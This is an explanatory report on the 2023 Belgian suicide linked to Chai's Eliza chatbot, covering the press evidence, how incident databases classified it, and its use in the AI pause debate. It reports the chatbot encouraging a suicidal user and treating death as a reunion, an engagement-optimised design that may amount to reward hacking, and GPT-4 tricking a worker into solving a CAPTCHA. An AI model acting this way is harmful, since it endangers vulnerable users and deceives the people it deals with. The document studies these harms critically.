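# The Chai Eliza case in AI incident databases and the AI risk debate of spring 2023

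## What was reported in Belgium in March 2023, and how far it is established

The Chai Eliza case concerns a Belgian man in his thirties who killed himself in early 2023, after six weeks of conversation with Eliza, a chatbot character on the commercial app Chai. The French-language Belgian daily La Libre made the death public on 28 March 2023 in *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza, my husband would still be here*. A Belgian minister and several AI researchers cited the case within days. The editors of a public database of AI failures added it, and it came up in the dispute over an open letter asking laboratories to pause training their largest AI models. Most later accounts of the death are based on the single La Libre article.

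### The article

The reporter, Pierre-François Lovens, spent about two hours with the man's widow and her parents. He also read the conversations, which the family had found on the man's computer and phone after his death. La Libre withheld the couple's names and called them Claire and Pierre. Claire wanted to keep her two young children out of the press and to spare other people what had happened to her husband.

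Pierre worked as a researcher in the health sector. According to Claire, all was well until about two years before the interview. His employer had encouraged him to start a doctorate, but the results of his latest publication disappointed him and he put the thesis aside. He began to read about climate change, as thoroughly as he did everything, and became obsessed with it and withdrew from his family. He came to believe that humans had no remedy left and that only technology, especially artificial intelligence, could avert disaster. He also became very religious.

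Six weeks before his death, Pierre started writing to Eliza. He told Claire that it was a chatbot from an American start-up, and at first she paid little attention. Soon he was typing morning and evening, and she compared it to a drug. According to La Libre, the conversations began with overpopulation, the limits of economic growth and what new technology could do about them, and the chatbot agreed with nearly everything Pierre wrote. Its replies later became stranger. When he worried about his wife and children, it answered that they were dead. In other replies, it told him that he loved Eliza more than Claire, and that he and Eliza would live together "as one person, in paradise". Claire said that Pierre turned towards mysticism and raised the idea of sacrificing himself if Eliza would take care of the planet and save humanity through AI.

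Claire is convinced that without Eliza her husband would still be alive. The article attributes the same view to a psychiatrist whom Pierre saw from time to time. It also reports a crisis about a year earlier, long before he discovered the chatbot, when Claire pushed him to go to a hospital emergency department. The psychiatrist on duty saw no reason to admit him or prescribe any treatment.

### The app, the model and the company's response

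Chai Research, a small company in Palo Alto, California, runs the app on which Pierre used the Eliza chatbot. Users pick a character or make one by writing its first message, facts for it to retain and a prompt that sets its manner. Vice's *He Would Still Be Here* (2023) mentions "possessive girlfriend" and "your goth friend" among the characters, and notes that the company did not market the app for mental health. Eliza was the default character, but Vice's search for the name also found several Elizas that users had made, with different personalities. La Libre does not specify which Eliza Pierre used.

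All these characters ran on a version of GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters that the research group EleutherAI released openly in 2021 as an alternative to OpenAI's GPT-3. (The introduction to the newspaper's article mistakenly credits "ChatGPT technology".) A model of this type continues a text with words that are likely to come next. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023), a paper by Chai's own researchers from that same month, describes how the company adapted GPT-J. The researchers first trained it further on novels and other literature, because they had found that ordinary dialogue data produced bland replies. They then trained a second, smaller model to estimate the probability that a user would find a given reply engaging. The training labels came from users' behaviour, and in the simplest version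 a reply counted as engaging if the user wrote anything back. In use, the system drew several candidate replies from the language model (four, in the first experiments) and showed the user the one with the highest score. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, the method lengthened the average conversation by up to 70 per cent and raised retention by more than 30 per cent.

Irvine and colleagues compared this system with a plain one, and no public evidence establishes which of the two produced Pierre's conversations. The paper does document the score Chai was optimising for, which does not penalise a reply that feeds a user's despair as long as the user keeps writing.

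The character's name recalls ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s. It did little more than rephrase what users typed, yet people became attached to it. The tendency to read understanding and feeling into a program's output has since been called the "ELIZA effect". The Chai character encouraged this tendency far more strongly than Weizenbaum's program could, because its replies professed love and jealousy. Vice points out that OpenAI and Google trained ChatGPT and Bard not to present themselves as emotional beings.

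Chai's founders, William Beauchamp and Thomas Rialan, did not blame EleutherAI, which supplied the model. Rialan told Vice that doing so would be inaccurate, because "all the optimisation towards being more emotional, fun and engaging" was Chai's own work. His statement does not establish how the chatbot's manner affected Pierre.

The company also added a crisis message, which appears under the chat when a user brings up suicide. Its timing can be inferred from De Standaard's *Chatbot encourages Belgian to commit suicide* (2023). Reporters at this Flemish daily had created a character on the app and posed as a depressed user. The chatbot produced a few replies meant to cheer them up and, moments later, replies in favour of suicide. No warning or referral appeared. They sent Rialan a screenshot, and he replied that the bots "are meant to be friends" and that the company had never intended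 harm. A few days later he sent a screenshot of the new warning, in place since Monday, which would be the day before Claire's interview came out. Beauchamp said the team had worked around the clock on the feature from the moment it heard of the death. When Vice tried the app afterwards, the app still gave dangerous information to a user who asked for it outright.

### What the published evidence consists of

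The best evidence is an extract from the last conversation, little more than a dozen lines long, which La Libre printed and described as verbatim. The chatbot asks Pierre why, if he wanted to die, he had not done so sooner. It asks about an earlier suicidal episode and whether he had been thinking of Eliza at the time. It then asks whether he still wants to join it, and he says that he does. In the extract, the chatbot never discourages him or suggests that he speak to anyone. Its leading questions take his wish to die for granted and treat death as a way of being together.

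Pierre's own lines matter as much. He mentions having been suicidal once before, after a Bible verse that he took for a sign from Eliza. The danger therefore began before the last conversation, and by then he had given the chatbot a place in his religious life. The newspaper chose the extract from six weeks of text and printed it without times, and Claire preferred not to give the date of the death, so a reader cannot tell whether hours or days passed between the chatbot's last reply and his death.

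The account of Pierre's life before and during those weeks rests entirely on Claire's testimony. She witnessed his anxiety, his isolation and the hours he spent typing. Her conviction that he would otherwise have lived is an inference, though one from the person who knew him best. The psychiatrist's opinion might have carried more weight, but the article gives it in a single sentence, with no name, quotation or diagnosis, and doesn't say whether the psychiatrist had read the conversations. Summaries then made this evidence sound stronger. Belga News Agency's *We will live as one in heaven* describes the doctor whom Pierre consulted "from time to time" as the psychiatrist who treated him.

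Neither the rest of the log nor any medical record has ever been published. Pierre Dewitte, a researcher at KU Leuven, told the newspaper Le Soir, as quoted by Vice, that the conversation history contained concrete exchanges about suicide. If he is right, the unpublished part is more damning than the published part, but outsiders cannot check it.

Later writers have tended to fill these gaps. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), which models risky conversations on real cases, lists Pierre under "Psychosis". None of the press reports gives that diagnosis; the closest is a remark in De Standaard that he had a history of psychological difficulties. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) argues that he must have believed, at least implicitly, that the chatbot was conscious, since he offered it a bargain and expected it to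 keep its side. That is a fair reading of the bargain as Claire reported it, but the paper takes its facts from a 2023 press article and notes that there is little systematic clinical documentation of such cases.

### The intermediary and the journalist who withdrew

The story reached the press through Mieke De Ketelaere, an engineer who teaches the ethical and legal side of AI at Vlerick Business School. She had argued on Terzake, a current-affairs programme of the Flemish public broadcaster VRT, that technology companies owed the public more accountability for systems such as ChatGPT. Claire's father saw the programme and wrote to her. De Ketelaere met the family, put them in touch with the newspaper and sat in on the interview.

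Lovens set out her reasons in a second piece that the paper ran the same day, *Launching chatbots without having first tested the effects is not normal* (2023). She argued that chatbot developers release their products and leave the effects to be discovered later, whereas a drug company has to test a treatment for side effects before selling it. She wrote that the chat should have stopped or given a warning once the word suicide came up, but that it went on as if nothing had happened. She also worried about children coming across the same chatbot. She wanted awareness campaigns for doctors, psychologists and the general public, and she wanted the European Commission to move chatbots into a stricter risk category in the AI law it was then preparing.

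De Ketelaere, who had read the log, also concluded from phrases such as "Oh, God no…" and "Work sucks" that somebody was amusing himself at Pierre's expense through the chatbot. She conceded that a character's makers could not type replies live, but thought they had fed it scraps of human dialogue. This conclusion deserves less confidence, because a model that Irvine and colleagues had trained on novels would produce such phrases on its own. Her remark to Lovens that "we are in the dark web" also doesn't fit an app that reporters at De Standaard downloaded without difficulty.

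Tim Verheyden, who covers social media and technology for VRT, had known of the case for weeks when the article appeared, as had the magazine Knack. He explained soon afterwards why he had not reported it. Before a planned conversation with the widow, he asked the intermediary about the company behind the chatbot, and whether Pierre had had psychological problems before he found Eliza, might have been psychotic, or was taking medication that can affect behaviour. Verheyden says he was told that such questions were intrusive and sensational, and that the purpose, a debate about safeguards, mattered more than the individual case. He does not name the intermediary, but his description of an AI expert whom the family had contacted fits De Ketelaere. Verheyden decided not to take part in the interview, and adds that he was by then no longer welcome.

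Verheyden did not deny that chatbots carry risks, and he agreed that the lack of any referral to suicide prevention services was a real failing. He objected that too simple a story was being pushed hard when nobody outside a small circle could assess the link between the conversations and the death. In his view, the published extract showed at most that the chatbot did not stop the man. This understates the significance of the chatbot's leading questions. Verheyden is right about the missing information, though, and the article fills in only part of it. The emergency visit answers his question about earlier problems, but his questions about psychosis and medication have no public answer.

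A family with small children has good reason to keep a medical history private, and the refusal to share it is no sign that anything was being hidden. It still weakens some claims more than others. De Ketelaere's demand for safeguards holds whatever Pierre's diagnosis, because a chatbot that carries on after a user mentions suicide is a hazard to anyone in crisis. But the headline's claim that Pierre would still be alive depends heavily on the answer to Verheyden's question.

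### Caused, contributed to, failed to prevent

Accounts of the case often confuse three claims about the chatbot's part in the death. The first is that the conversations caused it, meaning that Pierre would not have killed himself had he never opened the app. The second is that they contributed, meaning that they made his death more likely or brought it forward, alongside other factors, though he might have died without them. The third is that the chatbot failed to prevent the death, meaning that his messages gave it an occasion to respond protectively, such as by giving a helpline number or ending the chat, and it did not. This third claim leaves open whether such a response would have saved him. Most retellings use the word "encouraged", which describes the chatbot's output rather than its effect, and the extract largely justifies it.

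The public evidence supports the wording "failed to prevent". The extract shows a missed chance to intervene, De Standaard also saw no warning when it tested the chatbot, and Chai added one only afterwards.

The claim that Eliza "contributed to" Pierre's death is plausible but unproven. Eliza was part of the reasons he gave. He wrote of joining it and, by Claire's account, offered his life in exchange for its help. It is hard to see how he could have had quite those reasons without the chatbot. But his anxiety, his isolation and his hope that AI would rescue the planet all predated the six weeks. A worsening illness could have produced both the compulsive typing and the death, with the chatbot supplying the imagery. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (Krook, 2025) mentions the Belgian case alongside that of a British teenager, in which a coroner found that a system recommending images and videos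 had directly contributed to the death. A coroner can call for records and question witnesses, and none of the press reports on Pierre's death cites a finding of that kind.

The public evidence does not establish that the chatbot caused Pierre's death. Defending that claim would require at least the complete, dated chat log and Pierre's medical history, and even then it would depend on a judgment about what he would have done without the chatbot.

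## How incident databases recorded and classified the death

At least three public databases of AI failures list Pierre's death. Editors at the AI Incident Database (AIID), a project of the Responsible AI Collaborative, group news reports into numbered incidents. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which collects and labels news reports automatically. The third database is the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository. The AIID and the OECD have different criteria for including cases, so evidence that is sufficient for one may not be sufficient for the other.

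### What counts as an incident

*Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) gives the AIID's short definition of an incident: "An alleged harm or near harm event where an AI system is implicated." The definition requires an event, but an allegation is enough. The AIID uses the term "issue" for harm that has not yet happened or has not been detected.

The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an "implicated" system as one that played an important role in the chain of events, though not necessarily as the only or main cause. Editors are to ask whether the harm would probably have occurred in substantially the same way without the system. This is nearly as hard to establish as whether Eliza caused the death, which the public evidence does not settle. But editors only need a source that alleges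 the link, and Claire alleged it when she said that her husband would still be alive without Eliza. The phrase "in substantially the same way" also makes the test easier to meet, because someone who suspects that Pierre would have killed himself anyway can still accept that he would not have done so in order to join a chatbot.

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. The first harm it lists is "injury or harm to the health of a person or groups of people". An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The word "indirectly" makes the definition of an incident broad, but the definition does not include the word "alleged", so the system must still have led to the harm. In Pierre's case, that is plausible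 but unproven. Whatever one concludes about Pierre, the test by the De Standaard reporters was a hazard in the OECD's sense, and probably an issue in the AIID's, because a person in real crisis could have received the same replies.

### Incident 505

The AI Incident Database records Pierre's death as Incident 505, *Man Reportedly Committed Suicide Following Conversation with Chai Chatbot*. Sean McGregor is the entry's editor. The title cautiously uses "following", which gives the order of events without claiming that the conversation caused the death.

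The one-sentence description is less careful. It opens with "reportedly", but then states as fact that Eliza "encouraged the man to commit suicide to improve the health of the planet". The chatbot's replies in the published extract support "encouraged" but do not mention the planet. That part comes from Claire, who said that Pierre himself raised the idea of a sacrifice. Euronews' *AI chatbot blamed for 'encouraging' young father to take his own life* (2023), one of the reports in the record, also describes him proposing the sacrifice and the chatbot then encouraging him. The AIID description leaves out his proposal, so the whole idea seems to come from the chatbot. It also calls Eliza "a language model developed by Chai", when Eliza was a character and the model was Chai's adaptation of GPT-J, and it reduces six weeks of messages to "a conversation". Atherton and McGregor now tell editors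 to separate allegation from established fact in descriptions as well as titles, which a second "reportedly" would partly do here.

Under the heading "Alleged", the record lists Chai as both the developer, which built the system, and the deployer, which put it into use. It does not list EleutherAI, though an editor could have added it under the current guide, which also counts a supplier of the technology as a developer. The omission is consistent with Rialan's view, which did not blame EleutherAI.

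The record lists the harmed parties as "Belgian Man" and "Family and Friends of Deceased", which protects the family. It has no tags for the type of system or user. On the AI Incident Database's *Chai* page, which gathers the entries connected with the company, the tags "Chatbots", "Large language models" and "Chai users" lead only to Incident 636, a complaint that romantic chatbot apps harvested their users' data. A researcher who searched by tag for harm to Chai users would therefore find the privacy complaint and miss the death. The guide does not require editors to add the missing system tags to older records.

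The incident date is 27 March 2023, the day before La Libre published its interview with Claire. It cannot be the date of the death, because Verheyden had known of the case for weeks by then. Atherton and McGregor prefer the date of the harmful event and use the publication date of a news report only as a last resort. Claire had kept the date of the death private, so a date close to publication was a reasonable fallback, but the record contains no note explaining it. Sorting the database by date therefore places the death after the open letter on pausing the largest models, dated 22 March, although the death came first.

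The record contains seven press reports, two from La Libre and one each from The Brussels Times, De Standaard, Belga, Vice and Euronews. All seven base their account of the death on La Libre's interview, so they do not confirm it independently of one another. De Standaard and Vice also tested the app themselves. La Libre's second article covers the reaction of Mathieu Michel, the Belgian state secretary for digitalisation.

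The Brussels Times' *Belgian man dies by suicide following exchanges with ChatGPT* (2023) is first in the list. The headline wrongly names ChatGPT, and a few lines down the article identifies the model as GPT-J from EleutherAI. It then quotes Michel on the dangers of ChatGPT and mentions what OpenAI had admitted about its product, so a reader could easily conclude that OpenAI's chatbot was involved. AIID editors have to preserve a source's title and text as published, so the error stays in the record, but they kept OpenAI out of the developer field.

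The editors also selected one "similar incident" to show beside the record. In it, GPT-4 reportedly posed as a blind person to persuade a human to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. In both cases a language model influenced what a person did, but they have little else in common.

### The OECD entry

Language models wrote the title, summary and labels of the OECD's entry, *Belgian Man Dies by Suicide After AI Chatbot Encourages Self-Sacrifice*. The labels list the harm types as "physical (death)" and "psychological", and the affected stakeholders as "consumers". They omit Pierre's family, whom the AIID counts among the harmed. Neither the summary nor the reasoning names the company, Chai. The summary uses "reportedly" for the claim that the chatbot encouraged Pierre's suicidal thoughts, and attributes to his widow the view that he would otherwise be alive. The title,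 however, presents the encouragement as fact.

Below the summary, a machine-written paragraph explains why the monitor treats the event as an incident. It describes the system as a "ChatGPT-based chatbot", although the summary correctly names GPT-J. It also contradicts itself about the cause, stating in one sentence that the death "directly resulted from the interaction with the AI system" and in the next that the system's use "indirectly led to injury or harm".

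The OECD's method of producing entries makes such contradictions likely. A small model, GPT-4o mini, discards news events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each article separately, and the event takes the most common label. Another model, o3-mini, writes the summary and assigns the harm types from three articles by different outlets. The summary and the reasoning may therefore draw on different articles, and some of the 2023 articles referred to Eliza as ChatGPT. The OECD is applying this procedure retrospectively to events from before November 2024, which would include Pierre's death.

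The OECD's *ChatGPT Reinforces Paranoia Leading to Connecticut Murder-Suicide* makes the process easier to follow because it displays the reasoning for each article. In August 2025 the press reported that a former Yahoo executive had killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT validated his paranoid beliefs. The reasoning for the event as a whole, that ChatGPT "contributed indirectly to the fatal outcome", repeats word for word the reasoning for a single article on a Turkish news site. For other articles about the same deaths, the model wrote that ChatGPT's use "directly led to" the harm, or that ChatGPT "did not directly cause the harm". For a Fox News article, it described "direct harm" that the system had "caused indirectly".

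None of this affects the label, because the definition accepts either kind of link. But "directly resulted" in the Belgian entry should not be read as a finding. Read literally, the two entries imply that Eliza played a more direct part in Pierre's death than ChatGPT did in the Connecticut case, and neither entry gives evidence for that ranking.

### The defence that databases only index allegations

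Both organisations have a general answer to complaints about accuracy. Atherton and McGregor write that the AIID "does not independently adjudicate every factual claim", and that researchers should not take an incident title as a finding of legal liability or technical causation. The OECD says that it does not verify the news articles, marks its machine-written text as AI-generated, and asks readers not to report the entries as its official view.

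This is a good defence of including the case. A database that waited for a coroner's finding might have no record of Pierre, and nobody could then compare his death with later ones. The defence also covers the AIID's title and its "alleged" fields, which make clear what they contain. It works less well for the AIID's description, because a reader cannot tell that the clause about the planet loosely paraphrases what a widow told a newspaper. It is weakest for the OECD, because under the OECD's definition, calling something an incident means claiming that an AI system led to harm, and a disclaimer elsewhere on the page does not reduce that claim to an allegation.

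The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* use a stricter definition, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which requires a direct link between the harm and an AI system. The CSETv1 taxonomy is not among those applied to Incident 505, and an annotator applying it would be hampered by the missing chat log and medical history.

### The taxonomies

The record for Incident 505 lists two taxonomies. The first, from the MIT AI Risk Repository, divides AI risks into seven domains and 23 subdomains, and has separate fields for the entity behind the risk, its timing and whether it was intentional. The record places Pierre's death in the human-computer interaction domain, under the subdomain "overreliance and unsafe use". It gives the entity as "AI", the timing as "post-deployment" and the intent as "unintentional".

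These values come from an automated tool described in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025). The tool passes all the reports on an incident to Claude Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, which summarises them and picks the categories. The model rates the severity of the harm in a second request, which omits the reports' commentary because Mylius found that it contributed to errors. In his spot checks, the severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points in roughly a fifth of incidents. MIT, which publishes the results in an online tracker, says the tool agrees with expert consensus about as closely as two experts agree with each other, and warns that some classifications will be wrong.

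Mylius notes that the MIT scheme sorts types of risk and has no category for physical harm or loss of life, so he added a separate severity scale to cover them. None of the MIT values on Incident 505 indicates that anyone died.

The second taxonomy is called GMF, for goals, methods and failures. According to the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page, annotators record what a system was for, what technology it used and what technical fault led to the harm. They mark each label as "known" or "potential" and attach the passage of the report that supports it. This approach would suit a case with so many unknown details, but Incident 505 displays no GMF values. The system's purpose would be easy to enter, since "chatbot" is an existing label. The technical fault would be much harder, because neither "generalization failure" nor "distributional bias", two of the most common labels, describes a chatbot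 that goes along with a user's wish to die.

AIAAIC titled its entry "Belgian man commits suicide after bot relationship", without the word "reportedly". The repository's team has its own taxonomy, with nine types of harm. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which draws on both AIAAIC and the AIID, notes that this taxonomy classifies the resulting harm and not the breakdown that produced it. The paper also found that of 20 AIAAIC incidents and 16 AIID incidents with "agent" in the title, only six were in both databases.

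The choice of label affects case counts. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* files Pierre under psychosis and has a separate heading for suicide, so a count of the cases under the suicide heading would omit him.

### Harmful content, overreliance or system failure

The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page includes definitions, so readers can check the category the machine chose against the alternatives. Each category also implies who should act.

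"Exposure to toxic content" is the best supported of the categories. It is defined as AI exposing users to harmful or unsafe material, which "may involve providing advice or encouraging action". The published extract fits that definition closely, and journalists at De Standaard and Vice also obtained dangerous replies. The classification does not depend on Pierre's diagnosis or on what he believed about Eliza. Under it, responsibility lies with Chai, which could have filtered replies and shown a crisis message from the start, and with regulators, who could require such measures.

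The machine classification was "Overreliance and unsafe use", which covers users who anthropomorphise, trust or rely on an AI system and become dependent on it or form an inappropriate relationship with it. Unlike the content category, it captures Pierre's growing attachment over the six weeks, for which the evidence is mostly Claire's testimony. The obvious remedies are warnings, public education and doctors who ask patients about chatbots, much as De Ketelaere proposed. But the wording centres the problem on the user, and "unsafe use" suggests that Pierre misused the app. He used it as Chai intended, and Chai was training its chatbots for engagement.

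The other MIT values don't fit well with this one. "AI" as the entity means that the risk arose from the system's own decisions or actions, but it is people who over-rely, and it was Chai that decided to optimise for engagement. "Unintentional" is fair for the death but doubtful for the attachment, since Rialan described the work as making the chatbots more emotional and engaging.

A third possibility is "lack of capability or robustness", the largest subdomain, with 253 of the 988 incidents in the database's totals. It applies to systems that do not perform reliably under varying conditions, and using it here would treat the death as a problem for engineers and testers. De Ketelaere's comparison with drug trials supports the same view. But it's hard to say what malfunctioned, because by Chai's own engagement measure the chatbot was succeeding for as long as Pierre kept writing.

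The same domain has a subdomain for AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones, which may fit the case better than its title suggests. Its definition includes misaligned behaviour that people introduce during design, for example through reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its measure in a way its designers did not want. A simple example would be a chatbot that holds a suicidal man's attention by going along with him. Nobody outside Chai can confirm that this happened, because it is unknown whether Pierre's chatbot was using the engagement score. If it was, filtering single replies would not remove the cause, and Chai would have had to change what it was training its chatbots to do.

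## The death in the debate over the pause letter

In the week that La Libre published its interview with Claire, a much larger debate began about which AI systems companies should train. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, it called on governments to impose a moratorium. Within days, both the institute and one of the letter's best-known signatories cited Pierre's death.

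### The order of events

The pause letter is dated 22 March 2023, six days before La Libre's article. It became public about a week later, after someone broke an embargo on social media. Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, reported it for the business magazine Fortune on the morning of 29 March, so the two stories broke within about a day of each other. But the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus, in *I am not afraid of robots*, recalls that the text was already final when he first saw it, with perhaps 30 prominent names attached. No newspaper had reported the death by then, so the letter could not have cited it.

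The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) refers to the death. The page is dated 31 March, but the institute calls it a "live document" that it will keep updating, so the reference may have been added later. The institute also warns that its answers do not necessarily reflect the views of the letter's signatories, so any argument the page bases on the death is the institute's own.

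### Where the institute mentioned the death

The institute mentions the death in its answer to a sceptic's question, "What if I still think AGI is hype?" It describes AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that is competitive with the best humans at almost any task. It answers that, whatever the name, AI systems are growing more powerful and nobody knows their upper bound. It adds that malicious people can misuse them, and that "regular consumers might be misled, or worse, by their output". The institute gives three examples. In 2022, researchers showed that a model meant for designing drugs could produce biochemical weapons instead. OpenAI documented how GPT-4 could be prompted to trick a human worker into solving a CAPTCHA, the story that the AI Incident Database shows beside Incident 505. The third example is a news report that "an individual committed suicide after a 'conversation'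 with a GPT clone".

The next question is whether the institute is unconcerned about present harms. The institute says it is concerned, and that AI systems "of any capacity" cause harm. It lists discrimination and bias, misinformation, the concentration of economic power, effects on labour, weaponisation and environmental damage. Pierre's death is not on the list, although a small model like GPT-J would have illustrated "any capacity" well. Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, dated the same day, gives a similar list that also omits the death.

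The death appears in the answer about AGI instead of on the list of present harms, perhaps only because of hasty drafting. That placement presents it as an early sign of what increasingly powerful systems may do to ordinary users, rather than as a reason to regulate companion apps.

The institute's use of "after" is careful, since it gives only the order of events and doesn't claim a cause. The phrase "GPT clone" is less careful, because many readers of a page about models more powerful than GPT-4 will picture a copy of something close to GPT-4, when GPT-J imitated the much older GPT-3.

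### From one death to a pause

The institute never spelled out how the death supports a pause. The argument that its example suggests would run roughly like this:

1. A chatbot contributed to a man's death.
2. It did so because language models behave in ways their makers cannot predict, and this unpredictability persists or grows in larger models.
3. Halting the training of larger models would therefore reduce harm of this kind.

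It is plausible but unproven that Eliza contributed to Pierre's death. An advocate of a pause can accept that uncertainty, because a precautionary argument requires only a credible danger, and De Standaard's test of the app showed one whether or not the chatbot played a part in his death.

The claim about unpredictability is harder to assess. The letter warns of "unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities", meaning unplanned abilities that appear as models grow. Nobody at Chai chose Eliza's words, so its exact replies were unpredictable, but the general kind of reply was easier to foresee. On LessWrong, a forum whose users have long discussed AI risk, a user posted a translation of De Standaard's article under the title *Chatbot convinces Belgian to commit suicide*. One commenter wrote that such things were "entirely predictable" for a company that optimised its chatbots for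 engagement. Another said that OpenAI's standard techniques were enough to stop ChatGPT from encouraging suicide, and blamed EleutherAI and Chai for releasing models without them. If that is right, a larger model with proper safeguards would have been safer for Pierre than Eliza was.

Later cases have weakened this objection. Marcus, in *A few dark words about chatbots and death*, counts at least eight wrongful-death lawsuits against OpenAI over users of ChatGPT. In Austin Gordon's case, he cites a report that Gordon, according to the logs, tried to resist the chatbot's alleged encouragement to take his own life. These are allegations, but they concern models far larger than GPT-J, from a company that had trained its models against such replies. Evidently, the fault can occur even in larger models with safety training. The number of deaths is weak evidence that larger models carry more risk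 in any one conversation, because ChatGPT has far more users than Chai had.

The argument fails mostly in its conclusion that halting larger training runs would reduce such harm. The Future of Life Institute said the pause concerned "a very small pool of actors" and did not extend to systems already on the market. Chai had a handful of employees and was adapting a small model that anyone could download. Pierre could still have talked to Eliza even if every laboratory had begun the pause on the day EleutherAI released GPT-J in 2021.

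A defender of the pause could answer that small companies build on what large laboratories develop, so a delay at the laboratories would eventually delay what reaches companion apps. GPT-J existed because GPT-3 did, and Akhil notes that Meta's LLaMA model leaked within days of its release and that people could soon run it on their own computers. The point is reasonable for models in general, but a six-month pause would delay those apps by only about six months, and it is not obvious that this would help users like Pierre. One LessWrong commenter asked whether Eliza's model was too unreliable, or was capable but misaligned, meaning that it pursued the wrong goal. If it was too unreliable, a better model might have recognised the danger Pierre was in, and delaying better models would have a downside.

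### What else the letter asked for

The institute's stronger reply is that the pause letter asked for much more than a pause. Its demands included new regulators dedicated to AI, a system of auditing and certification, and liability for harm that AI causes. The institute writes in its FAQ that it hopes a pause would "help channel the political will" for such measures.

Several of them could have applied to Chai. A regulator could have required the company to include a crisis message from the start, which it added only after the death. An auditor who posed as a depressed user would probably have found what De Standaard's reporters found. Liability would have given Chai a financial reason to look for the problem itself. It might not have helped Claire, though, because she would probably have had to prove that the chatbot caused the death, which the public evidence doesn't settle.

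Other parts of the letter would not have applied to Eliza. The letter calls for oversight of "highly capable AI systems" and large pools of computing power, and for safety research on "today's powerful, state-of-the-art systems". GPT-J was neither highly capable nor state of the art by March 2023. The death therefore supports the letter's general demands for regulation fairly well but hardly supports the pause.

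The Future of Life Institute has since addressed companion apps directly. In March 2026 it announced a partnership with Florida state agencies on dangerous companion apps, which was to produce a training curriculum for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harms.

### The Belgian open letter

Days after the pause letter became public, Nathalie Smuha, Mieke De Ketelaere, Mark Coeckelbergh, Pierre Dewitte and Yves Poullet published an open letter about manipulative AI. The pause letter defined the danger by how powerful a model was, but theirs was concerned with what a chatbot does to the person using it, a danger that does not depend on the model being larger than GPT-4. A reader who commented on Marcus's essay about the case summarized the Belgian letter's argument as a claim that people cannot help responding to chatbots.

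Two of the five had already spoken about Pierre. Dewitte told Le Soir, in remarks that Vice quoted, that "an extremely strong emotional dependence" had led Pierre to suicide. The dependence fits Claire's account, but the published evidence does not establish that it led to his death.

In an interview with Lovens on 28 March, De Ketelaere expressed worries that differed considerably from those behind the pause. She did share one of them, complaining that engineers were driven by competition and wanted to win the race to AGI. But she thought people should worry less about ChatGPT than about unsupervised developers, since OpenAI and Microsoft at least could not risk doing whatever they liked. She objected that anyone could copy an open model endlessly and feed it any data. As an example of manipulation, she cited a passage in the log where Eliza assured Pierre that it remembered an earlier discussion,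 which she called a lie told to make the chatbot seem human. She wanted chatbots moved to a stricter legal category, either "high risk" or "unacceptable", which would have applied to Chai's product whatever the size of its model.

The reader who summed up the Belgian letter doubted that it had identified anything new. He wrote that people cannot help responding to King Lear or Batman either, and that Goethe's novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther* allegedly set off a wave of suicides after 1774. One possible difference is that a publisher can read a novel before selling it, whereas nobody read Eliza's replies before Pierre did. Another is that Eliza asked Pierre himself why he had not died sooner, while Goethe's book did not put that question to a particular reader. A commenter on *Chatbot convinces Belgian to commit suicide* came close to this second point by imagining the same dialogue performed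 on a stage, or chosen line by line in a video game. The commenter thought someone like Pierre would be much less likely to die after watching or playing it, because he would not be taking part as himself.

### Gary Marcus's position

Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University, signed the pause letter and urged others to sign the Belgian one. In August 2022 he had predicted that the first chatbot-related death would occur in 2023, perhaps by suicide, and WIRED published the prediction that December. When news of Pierre's death broke, one comment on LessWrong mentioned the prediction, and another suggested that the death could settle a question on Manifold, a site where people bet on forecasts. Whether the prediction came true depends on what "related" means. Marcus later wrote that it "came to pass", but conceded that causality was hard to prove.

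His support for the pause was qualified from the start. In *A temporary pause on training extra*, he announced that he had signed but asked how anyone could tell what counted as more powerful than GPT-4 when OpenAI had published so little about it. He later admitted in *I am not afraid of robots* that he had never thought the moratorium realistic and disliked the letter's hype about AGI, but had signed because he wanted people to speak up together. NPR's *Tech leaders urge a pause in the out-of-control artificial intelligence race* (2023) reported that he worried more about widely deployed "mediocre AI" than about machines improving themselves beyond human control.

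He would have preferred a different moratorium, which he had proposed a month earlier with the Canadian member of parliament Michelle Rempel Garner. It would have banned wide-scale deployment, but not research, until regulators could require evidence of safety and a phased release, as they do for medicines. This proposal fits Pierre's case much better than the pause does, because it was aimed at products in use, and Chai's had five million users, according to a figure from Beauchamp that Fox News repeated.

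Marcus's first public comment on the death was a tweet. According to Verheyden, he shared the story with the words "Can we stop pretending there are no risks". His April 2023 essay was more careful, although it described the six weeks of conversation as "a period of months". He called causality "murky" and wrote that nobody could know for sure, but that there was some reason to think the chatbot had contributed. He did not hold it wholly responsible, since Pierre was clearly already vulnerable. He worried about the intimacy that people develop with chatbots and about how many were being released with almost no regulation. He expected more such incidents, perhaps "hundreds or thousands".

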